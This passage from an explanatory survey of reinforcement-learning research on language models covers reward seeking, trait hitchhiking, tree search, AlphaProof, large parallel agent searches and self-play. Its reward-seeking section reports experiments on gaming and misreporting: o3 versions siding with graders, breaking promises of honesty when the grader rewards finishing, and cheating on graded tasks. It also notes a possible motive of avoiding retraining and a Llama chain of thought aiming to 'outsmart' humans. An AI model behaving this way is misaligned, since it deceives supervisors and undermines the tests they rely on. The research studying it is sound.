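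For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. When tested on measurement alone, the model can measure a block ten times and average the results. If it measures each block only once in the full task and then picks the wrong ones, it has failed to use an ability it has. A model that couldn't take averages would build an equally short tower but score higher for goal-directedness.

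The tasks called for gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans, separately and in combination. Most models weren't fully goal-directed, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only moderately. These results may not hold now, because the models date from early 2025 and developers have since trained their successors much more heavily on long tasks. The method also depends on the prediction being right. If a model can do each subtask but can't keep track of all of them together, its missing ability looks like a lack of effort.

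More goal-directedness isn't always better. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* notes that many ethical principles rest on the idea that the end doesn't justify every means, and an agent willing to do anything to finish Pokémon Red might edit the saved game.

### Reward seeking

Measuring a model's effort towards a stated goal doesn't reveal whether it has another goal. Good behaviour doesn't rule one out either, and Arghal and colleagues warn that it becomes weaker evidence as systems get more capable. The CoinRun agent had learned to run to the end of the level, which only coincided with its reward in training. For a language model, one thing that always coincides with reward is the approval of whatever does the scoring.

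Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the process that scores a model the **grader**, which in training might be a set of tests for a program. They define **reward seeking** as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As far as anyone knows, the boat that circled for points was not reward seeking, because its training had made circling likely, which required no notion of a score. A reward seeker would stop circling if it came to believe that the grader no longer rewarded it.

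The definition doesn't specify why a model would seek reward. It might value reward as an end in itself, or satisfy the grader to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding further training that would change it. Both motives lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic case as an AI that wants high reward on its current task, and argues that several similar motivations are about as plausible and carry different risks.

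A reward-seeking model causes little trouble while the grader rewards what the developers want. It becomes a problem when the grader is flawed or absent, or when the model mistakes a safety test for something it should score well on. Training against bad behaviour may not help, since the model may learn only what that particular grader penalises.

Some models write openly about their graders. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a version of o3 from late in its training, answered with an even number. In tests designed to bring this behavior out, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so someone reading only the chains of thought would miss some cases.

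### Teaching o3 that its grader had changed its mind

A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, couldn't simply write the new beliefs in the prompt. The beliefs were false and often silly, so the model might reject them or suspect a test. GPT-5.5 did suspect a test when a prompt put the grader's preferences in conflict with the user's, and it submitted the code that the user would prefer.

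The researchers trained the model being studied to hold the belief. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, from an imaginary world in which the belief was true. They then trained the model being studied on these documents, as it had been trained on ordinary text during pretraining. The documents described only what the grader rewards, and never how AI models respond, because a model could copy the behavior described.

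Most of the beliefs were about coding style. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or a one-line comprehension, and neither is more correct. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it might be seeking reward, or it might have guessed that users like them too. Early trials ran into this problem. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to respect the law, and began to use them.

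So they always taught two beliefs that pulled in opposite directions:

1. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Another copy learned the reverse.
3. Both copies did the same coding tasks, and the team counted how often each used comprehensions.

If the first copy uses comprehensions more often than the second, the model is siding with the grader. The measure of how strongly is a difference in log odds:

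$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. With rates of 80% and 50%, $\Delta$ is about 1.4. A plain difference in percentages would understate changes in a habit that the model already shows nearly always or nearly never, because there's little room left to move. On the log-odds scale, going from 50% to 60% counts the same as going from 90% to about 93%.

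They tested the method on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short Python tasks, it identified the right one each time.

They then applied it to o3 at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When two other parties disagreed, such as users and the leadership, the versions differed little. This makes it unlikely that later versions just absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened all the gaps.

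The team repeated the test with dishonesty, which, unlike coding style, can be harmful. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set described the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
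|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it honest, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task done at any cost. Its honesty depended on what it thought would score well, and it often said so in its chain of thought.

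Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Versions of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

The results have several limits, some of which Højmark and colleagues point out. The tests cover mainly coding tasks, where the researchers expected reward seeking to be strongest, and the rise during training varied from test to test. In some environments the models often failed to recall the new beliefs, and the documents may have favoured one party in ways nobody noticed. In the honesty test, both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below where it had started, probably because they mentioned honesty so much. The public version of o3 had been through safety training, so these figures don't describe it.

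### How general is it?

Evidence from other models is mixed. Anthropic's own tests, which Højmark and colleagues summarise, found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This indicates that the model was using its representation of the grader. The same kind of intervention separated real from apparent plans in the Sokoban agent.

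*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the Højmark experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's developers had published copies of the model from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This was one person's project on a training course, and a single failure with a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does count against the idea that any amount of such training makes a model a reward seeker. Olmo's training may have been too small or too uniform to produce the effect, or the method may not work as well on that model.

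The trait can also be confined to certain situations. In an August 2026 study described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model often cheated on graded tasks, but like ordinary Claude, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It complied when the researchers told it that its response would be graded and put a visible grader in its surroundings.

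This is somewhat reassuring because the cheating didn't spread to everything the model did. It also means that a safety test that doesn't look like a graded task could miss the cheating entirely.

### Why a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

None of these graders rewarded the model for thinking about graders. Redwood Research's general explanation is the behavioural selection model, in which how common a pattern of thought becomes depends on how likely it was initially and how much it causes behaviour that training reinforces.

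Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this a precise form. They score each possible answer for a trait, such as agreeing with the user. If $s$ is an answer's score and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability, the average level of the trait, $T$, changes by

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

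This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The first term, the covariance, is positive when answers with the trait gain more probability than answers without it. The second term accounts for changes in an answer's own score. It's zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text alone, since a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

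Here is a made-up case. A user suggests an answer to a question, and the reward depends only on whether the model's answer is right. One training step makes right answers 1.35 times as likely and wrong ones 0.85 times as likely:

| Kind of answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Right, follows the user's hint | 20% | 27% |
| Right, ignores the hint | 10% | 13.5% |
| Wrong, follows the hint | 20% | 17% |
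| Wrong, ignores the hint | 50% | 42.5% |

Before the step, 40% of answers followed the hint, and afterwards 44% did. Training did not directly reward following the hint, but following it was correlated with being correct.

Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions, each accompanied by a hint from "another person", and earned reward only for correct answers. They varied how often the hint was right from 10% to 90% and trained the model with GRPO-style updates. They then measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint pointed to that answer than when the hint pointed to a different wrong one. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. With four options, such hints are at least twice as accurate as guessing, so a model that is poor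 at arithmetic can earn more reward by following them.

The equation tracked the change closely. This is unsurprising because it is true by definition for any step that shifts probability among answers, and the researchers needed the updated model from each step to calculate $\omega$. The equation can show which traits training has favoured so far, but forecasting which ones it will favour also requires knowing which traits will go along with success.

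Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offer a framework for those pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They checked it on several training methods and models. The framework predicts that, with the total amount of training held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as trying to find out what the grader rewards (reward seeking).

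*Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, explains the reasoning with a simpler model. In each environment, an attempt either reasons about reward or uses a trick that works only there. Both approaches can improve with practice until they do equally well. Suppose there is enough compute for 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the trick might get nearly all of the practice. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each trick gets at most 100 attempts, while reasoning about reward can improve with practice from all of them. In simulations, even a model that started with very little tendency to reason about reward learned to do so if its training was varied enough.

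The conclusion assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between environments at least as well as the local tricks do. The post lists other simplifications, such as sorting every attempt into one of two kinds and assuming that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that also thinks about reward. A reader commented that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour general skills of every kind, and the post's model doesn't establish that reward seeking would outgrow useful skills.

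If the prediction holds, varying the training tasks, the most direct remedy for a misgeneralised goal, would be less effective. Moving the coin separated the wrong goal from the reward in CoinRun, but adding more kinds of task doesn't separate the grader's approval from the reward, because the grader assigns the reward in every training task. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that a model that does what its developers want and a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward may behave identically throughout training, leaving no difference for training to penalise.

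## Tree search brought back to language models, 2025–2026

DeepSeek tried to train a language model with tree search, as AlphaZero was trained, but abandoned the attempt. Other researchers continued, and some have worked out why the method that succeeded in Go goes wrong on text.

The rules of Go define the legal moves, determine who won, and show when two lines of play have reached the same position. Tree search over text needs substitutes for these rules. A move could be a single token, but then a long solution is thousands of moves deep. It could be a whole solution, so that each branch is a rewritten version of the solution above it. Many systems use a unit in between, such as a line or a reasoning step. In their survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues note that smaller steps allow finer guidance but add branches and computation.

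A search also needs a score for a half-finished argument, such as a value network's estimate or the model's own rating. If the scores track correctness poorly, a wider search finds more of the arguments that the scorer overrates, and extra compute can make the answers worse. Wei and colleagues add that the best way to pass scores up the tree depends on the task. Taking the maximum works well for code because one working program is enough, while averaging is steadier for maths, where the scores are noisier.

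An ordinary tree search over text does not recognize when two branches mean the same thing. It treats "let x be the smaller number" and "call the smaller number x" as unrelated because the strings differ, whereas a chess program can detect that two orders of moves led to the same board.

### More search, worse answers

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, tested how an AlphaZero-style search performed as they gave it steadily more compute. They used Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, after training it further on worked solutions. Each move in the search was one line of text. A value network, trained on 51 sampled solutions to each training problem, estimated whether an unfinished solution would end in the right answer. The team added compute by increasing the number of trial runs, the number of candidate lines and the depth of the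 tree.

| Tokens per problem | Grade-school maths (GSM8K), standard search | GSM8K, repaired search | Game of 24, standard search | Game of 24, repaired search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium budget | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large budget | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the small budget was 500 to 2,000 tokens and the large one was 16,000 to 18,000. The standard search did worse with the large budget than with about a tenth as many tokens.

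Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees that led to wrong answers. Most trial runs had gone to a few of the candidate lines, and the imbalance grew with the budget. The search favours the most visited line, so a line that looked good early collected visits and was then chosen because of them. In Go, the visit count is a safeguard because further play corrects a bad estimate, but a value network that overrates one line of a solution will probably overrate the next few. Hamrick and colleagues had seen a similar decline when they gave MuZero agents far more search than in training.

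The repair changes how the search divides its trial runs among the candidate lines. It uses **Sequential Halving**, a procedure for finding the best of several options with a fixed number of trials. With 8 candidates and 24 trial runs, it goes like this:

| Round | Candidates left | Trial runs for each | Trial runs used | Candidates dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
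| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

By the end, the last two candidates have had seven trial runs each, so an early favourite can't win just because the other was tested less. The search adds the winning line to the solution and starts again from there.

To decide which candidates survive a round, the software gives each one the score

$$g + \ln p + (50 + N_{\max})\,v$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for the line, $v$ is the line's average value so far, $N_{\max}$ is the largest number of visits to any candidate, and $g$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. Before the first round, $v$ is not used, and keeping the eight lines with the highest $g + \ln p$ is equivalent to sampling eight different lines according to the model's probabilities. After that, the values from the trial runs quickly outweigh those probabilities. With one visit each, a lead of 0.1 in value adds 5.1 to a line's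 score, while being ten times as probable adds 2.3.

Ugadiarov and colleagues also removed each of the repair's two parts separately, in a setting where the full method scored 60.1%. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points without Sequential Halving, which divides up the trial runs, and by 1.7 points without the Gumbel noise.

The repaired search never got worse with more compute, but it gained only 3.3 points on GSM8K while using at least eight times as many tokens. A simpler method, in which the value network picked the best of 32 complete solutions, scored 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on the Game of 24. Tree search therefore helped a lot on the Game of 24 and little on GSM8K, the same pattern Tree of Thoughts showed with GPT-4. Llama2-7B is a weak model by 2026 standards and doesn't write long chains of thought, so a thinking model might gain less from tree search.

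### Two wordings of one idea

Even a search that divides its trial runs sensibly can waste them on repetition. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real search tree. Branches A and B solve a problem by the same substitution and reach the same quadratic equation in different words, while branch C uses a different method. The search has visited A eight times, and B and C once each. UCT, the standard selection rule, gives B and C the same exploration bonus, although the visits to A have already provided a good deal of information about B's method.

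Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-counts dealt with the same problem in Atari games. Zhang and colleagues compute theirs with a **coin-flipping network**, which works as follows:

1. Each time the search produces a piece of reasoning, the software takes the language model's internal activity for it and flips a row of coins, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails.
2. A small predictor learns to guess the row from the activity. The coins are random, so its best guess is the average of all the rows it has seen with that activity.
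3. After one sighting, every number in the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After $n$ sightings, heads and tails partly cancel and the squares average about $1/n$.
4. Dividing 1 by the average square gives back a count. Four sightings give squares averaging about 0.25, and a count of about 4.

Similar reasoning produces similar activity, so training the predictor on one wording also shrinks its guesses for another. The search then uses the resulting count in place of the number of visits in the UCT formula. To get one number for a whole branch, the software averages over the least familiar stretches of text, so that routine phrases don't make a new idea look familiar.

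Zhang and colleagues also proved how much fragmented counts can cost. They considered a search that repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options, where some options are only different wordings of one idea and pay equally well. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best option's average reward and that of a worse idea. Over $T$ picks, a UCT-style rule spends about $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ trials on each worse option before it has seen enough. With $T$ at 10,000 and a gap of 0.5, that is about 74 trials. If the idea comes in four wordings with separate counts, the rule pays four times, or about 295 trials. The total reward lost, called regret, follows the same pattern:

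$$R_{\text{separate}} \approx 2\ln T \sum_c \frac{m_c}{\Delta_c}, \qquad R_{\text{shared}} \approx 2\ln T \sum_c \frac{1}{\Delta_c}$$

where $m_c$ is the number of wordings of idea $c$. If every worse idea has $m$ wordings, separate counts multiply the loss by $m$. A second theorem extends this to trees. Both describe the limit of very long searches, and both assume that the shared counts group the wordings perfectly.

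In practice the grouping is rough. When Zhang and colleagues updated the predictor 16 times on one branch, the counts of other branches with the same reasoning rose by 5.5%, while those of branches with different reasoning fell by 3.2%. Both changes are in the intended direction, but the rise is much smaller than it would be if branches with the same reasoning shared their counts.

On five maths contests, with models that could also call tools, the method still beat standard MCTS by 4.96 percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B (32.79% against 27.83%) and by 4.37 points with Qwen3-4B (66.50% against 62.13%). On questions that require searching Wikipedia, the gains were 2.26 and 1.71 points with two other models. Zhang and colleagues think these gains were smaller because the searches branch less, with about 1.8 effective first moves compared with 4.1 in maths, so there are fewer wordings to confuse.

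It isn't clear that the theorem explains the gains. The team froze the predictor after training, so the counts don't change as the search visits branches for a new question. They reflect how familiar a kind of reasoning was in training. Yet switching from ordinary to learned counts only when answering new questions added 3.79 points for the larger model and 2.71 for the smaller. That part of the gain must come from steering the search towards reasoning that was rare in training, which is a different benefit from sharing counts between two wordings in the same tree.

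### Trees inside the training loop

AlphaZero's search also supplied its training targets, which DeepSeek couldn't reproduce. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *DeepSearch*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through extensive ordinary reinforcement learning. To save compute, they searched only on problems the model had failed in all four test attempts, and stored any correct solutions for reuse.

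In DeepSearch, each step of a solution is a node in the tree. A correct ending scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and this score is passed back along the path with less weight for earlier steps, so a step halfway along gets half. Training then compares each step's score with the average result of the whole tree. A step that led to a right answer in a tree of mostly wrong ones gets strong credit, whereas GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit. If the search finds no correct solution, the model learns from the wrong one it was most confident about.

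The first version lowered the model's average over six maths tests from 61.70% to 60.27%, and the team needed several changes to raise it to 62.95%. One was to compare all the unexpanded nodes in the tree at once instead of walking down from the root on every trial run. Giving each step its own credit, instead of giving every step the final result as an earlier version did, added only about half a point.

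Wu and colleagues stress that DeepSearch used 5.7 times less compute than the longest run of extra ordinary training, which reached 62.02%. A comparison at equal compute is more informative. With about 330 GPU hours, ordinary training reached 61.78%, so tree search added 1.17 points. The gain is real but small, and it came after ordinary training had nearly stopped improving.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments separate search during training from search when answering. Their comparison method, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO that uses plain sampling. The scores are averages over the five contests:

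| How the model trained | Qwen2.5-7B, plain sampling | Qwen2.5-7B, standard MCTS | Qwen3-4B, plain sampling | Qwen3-4B, standard MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (DAPO) | 21.63% | 27.54% | 51.96% | 59.67% |
| Standard MCTS | 22.33% | 27.83% | 53.29% | 62.13% |
| MCTS with learned counts | 24.25% | 29.00% | 54.00% | 63.79% |

Searching at answer time added 4 to 10 points in every row, while training with a standard tree instead of plain sampling added at most 2.5 points. The first figure overstates the benefit of search, because the search uses more compute than a single chain and rewards endings that agree with the majority, which a simple vote among chains would also do. Zhang and colleagues cite another 2026 comparison in which tree-based training did about as well as GRPO.

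The case for trees in training may rest more on saving compute, because the model generates the opening steps that attempts share only once. *R²-Searcher* (2026) calculates that a branch from a random point takes about half as much compute as a full attempt, so two full attempts and four branches take as much as four separate attempts but give six results. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that the TreePO method cut the compute used to generate answers by up to 43% by reusing stored computation.

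Trees built for training are also much smaller than those built for answering. *Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget* (2026) points out that a search at answer time may use orders of magnitude more compute and keeps only the best attempt, while training uses every attempt, good or bad, to adjust the model. Because training trees have so few branches, the choice of where to branch matters. Existing methods mostly branch where the model is least certain of its next token, but *EPIG-Tree* (2026) treats the best place to branch as an open question.

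*TreeFlex* (2026) drops step-by-step credit and lets the agent choose which earlier point in its search tree to return to. The whole search counts as one attempt and gets one reward, with separate penalties for particular faulty turns. The reward doesn't favour any shape of tree. A thinking model does something similar inside a single chain, but the *TreeFlex* agent can return to an earlier state without carrying along everything it has written since.

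### Credit for each token, without a tree

Researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team took another route to finer credit. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FIPO*, start from the fact that training changes some tokens' probabilities more than others. Partway through an update, the software compares each token's probability with its probability under the model that wrote the answer. It then weights each token by what has happened to the tokens after it:

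$$w_t = \exp\Big(\sum_{k \ge t} 2^{-(k-t)/32}\,\Delta_k\Big)$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in the log probability of token $k$. A change 32 tokens later counts half as much as one at the token itself. If the sum is 0.1, the weight is 1.105, and an advantage of +1.73 becomes +1.91.

In the main experiment the team kept the weights between 1 and 1.2, so a token could get up to 20% more credit than in the ordinary method but never less. A large weight means that training is already pushing the model towards the tokens that follow, so FIPO strengthens that trend without checking whether the reasoning is right. The team also had to leave out tokens whose probability had changed too much, because an early version became unstable after about 70 steps and its answers got shorter.

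A 32-billion-parameter model trained with FIPO scored 56% on AIME 2024 and 43% on AIME 2025, compared with 50% and 38% when trained with DAPO on the same data. The average chain grew from about 4,000 tokens to over 10,000. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm*, the DAPO model continued to stop at the first answer it found, while the FIPO model began checking its answers by other methods, for example by redoing an algebra problem with geometry.

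FIPO beat plain sampling, but its model used about two and a half times as much test-time compute. Some of the gain may come from longer chains, and a baseline that learned to write chains as long might close part of the gap. Ma, Yang and colleagues tested FIPO only on maths.

### AlphaProof: a game with a referee

Formal mathematics avoids most of the problems that make text hard to search. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a person or program proves a theorem by entering short commands called **tactics**. After each tactic, Lean shows the facts established so far and the goals that remain. A small trusted program checks the finished proof.

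The idea of treating theorem proving as a game is older than language models. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that guided its proof search with Monte Carlo trial runs and what it had learned from earlier attempts. It solved over 40% more problems than a baseline with the same number of inference steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), also treated theorem proving as a game, at a much larger scale.

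In AlphaProof, a state is the proof state that Lean displays, and a move is a tactic. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. The search uses a version of AlphaZero's PUCT rule. Lean runs every proposed tactic, and the software discards those that fail. The software also merges tactics that lead to the same state, ignoring the names and order of assumptions, so that two wordings of one step don't compete for trial runs.

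Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so the network learns to prefer short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, all of them must be proved, and AlphaProof scores the position by the hardest one. If one subgoal needs 3 more tactics and another needs 8, the value is −8. The search works first on the subgoal that looks harder, because proving the easier one is useless if the other is impossible to prove. A wrong tactic only wastes time, so AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and, unlike AlphaZero, never commits to a move.

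AlphaZero could start every game from the same board, but a prover needs many different theorems. After pretraining on code and mathematics and practising on 300,000 steps from human proofs, the network learned in a loop:

1. **Translate.** A version of Google's Gemini turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation was still useful, because the program could try to prove or disprove whatever it said.
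2. **Assign.** A scheduler favoured statements that were new or that the program sometimes solved, and allowed a longer search after recent failures.
3. **Search.** The program looked for a proof or a disproof, chosen at random.
4. **Train.** The network learned to predict the tactics in successful proofs and the number still to come. Failed attempts taught it nothing.

Credit assignment is much easier for Lean proofs than for a thinking model's reasoning, because every tactic in a finished proof is valid. A proof may still include unnecessary tactics, which a penalty for each tactic discourages. The training loop took about 80,000 TPU-days and the translations about 100,000.

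For the hardest problems, AlphaProof goes on learning after it has seen the question. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and a copy of the network trains on them with the same loop. In the terms used for game programs, this is background planning for a single position. The table gives the share of problems solved on three sets of contest problems:

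| System | Compute per problem | School contests (miniF2F) | Past International Olympiads, without geometry | Putnam, a university contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | – | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | – | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, learning on variants | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

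More search kept helping here, the opposite of what Ugadiarov and colleagues found with the standard method on text, but with diminishing returns. Searching 360 times longer added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems, and learning on variants, with another thousandfold increase, added 14.6. The network also learned to do much of what the search had done, so later versions needed far fewer trial runs to solve the same share of problems, as in AlphaGo Zero. The comparison with the other two systems is looser, since they came from different teams with different budgets, and the school-contest figures use slightly different versions of the problems.

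At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each, after experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42, one point below gold. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past Olympiads, where it solved 20% of those problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory. Hubert and colleagues warn that contest problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics also requires new ones.

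Other proof systems have moved closer to thinking models. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how Kimina-Prover mixes ordinary reasoning with pieces of Lean code in one chain, and how ProofNet++ sends Lean's error messages back to the language model so that it can correct itself. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to break a theorem into subgoals, which revives the hierarchical methods of the 1990s. These systems still use Lean to check proofs, but the language model decides more of what to try.

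### Ten thousand agents

The simplest way to search over text is to run many chains in parallel, without a tree. Ma, Yang and colleagues' FIPO model scored 56% on AIME 2024 with one chain and 73% when the most common answer among 32 chains was used, a gain almost three times as large as the one from FIPO itself. At least one of the 32 chains was right on 83% of questions, so on 10% of questions the vote picked a wrong answer even though a chain had found the right one.

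A reliable checker recovers those points and makes it worthwhile to try many times even when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%, and Lean can identify a successful proof, while a vote among the attempts would be useless.

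OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from the largest known search of this kind. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit, in finite time. OpenAI encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the solution had received this guidance.

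The agents took about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent another 17 translating the proof into Lean and checking it. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. That is about 13 million tokens for each of the roughly 10,000 agents, well over a thousand times as many as R1 used on a typical contest problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars".

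This has a good deal in common with tree search. The groups provide breadth, the follow-up prompts provide depth, and pooling the insights serves as backup, since results from one branch change where the others go next. But no formula like PUCT divides up the effort. A language model judged which results were useful, and it could recognise when two groups had the same idea in different words, which ordinary visit counts miss. People chose the problem and organised the groups. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI began after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem, and the credit is in dispute.

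Scale evidently mattered less for an easier problem. Nearly 100 agents settled a question about the related Euler equations in about 50 hours, or some 5,000 agent-hours, compared with about 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. These figures don't show how much parallel search contributed, because OpenAI was also using a new internal model that it calls "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

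## Self-play, learned simulators and learning from experience, 2025–2026

OpenAI's agents worked on a problem that people had chosen, and thinking models train mostly on problems that people wrote or collected. AlphaZero did not need people to supply problems, because it trained by playing against itself. Researchers are now trying to give language models a similarly endless source of practice. They have also revived two other ideas from game-playing AI: practising inside a learned simulator and learning from the results of an agent's own actions.

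### What Go provides for free

Programs from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero could improve by self-play because a copy of the program was an equally strong opponent and the rules determined exactly who won. Each side won about half the games, so the results were informative at any skill level.

Open-ended tasks, such as fixing software, have no opponent that improves with the solver. A model that practises on a fixed set of problems eventually solves some of them every time and fails the others every time, and GRPO learns nothing from either kind. Open-ended tasks such as essay writing also lack a rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

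**Asymmetric self-play** usually replaces the game opponent. One model sets problems and another, often a copy of the first, tries to solve them. The setter earns the most reward for problems the solver gets right only some of the time. A program that checks answers replaces the game's rules. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most of this work stays in code and maths because automatic checkers give reliable rewards there.

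### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own puzzles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model set and solve small programming puzzles. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The software then hides one of the three parts, and the model has to work it out. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1, with input 3 and output 7:

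- **Deduction.** The model sees the program and the 3, and predicts the 7.
- **Abduction.** It sees the program and the 7, and looks for an input that produces it.
- **Induction.** It sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program. Python tests that program on pairs the model hasn't seen.

A Python check also rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

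The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The setter receives $1 - r$, where $r$ is the fraction of attempts in which the solver solves the puzzle, but it receives nothing if $r$ is 0 or 1. For example, the setter receives 0.75 for a puzzle solved in two of eight attempts and 0.125 for one solved in seven.

The table gives average scores on standard tests of code and maths for models with 7 billion parameters:

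| Model | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, pretrained only | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary instruction-trained version | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Best rival, trained on 57,000 human-chosen problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The coding model gained 15 points in maths from training only on code puzzles, and larger models gained more overall. The plain model, however, only matched the version its developer had already trained in the ordinary way, so self-play replaced human data here without greatly improving on the results.

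The trained puzzle setter, the part of the method most like a Go opponent, mattered least. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the setter for new puzzles without training it, the plain model's overall score fell by only 1.4 points.

In one run with a Llama model, the chain of thought described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The training did not reward this aim, and one passage is weak evidence that the model had it. Zhao and colleagues still conclude that a system that sets its own tasks needs human oversight.

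### SPIRAL: real opponents, small games

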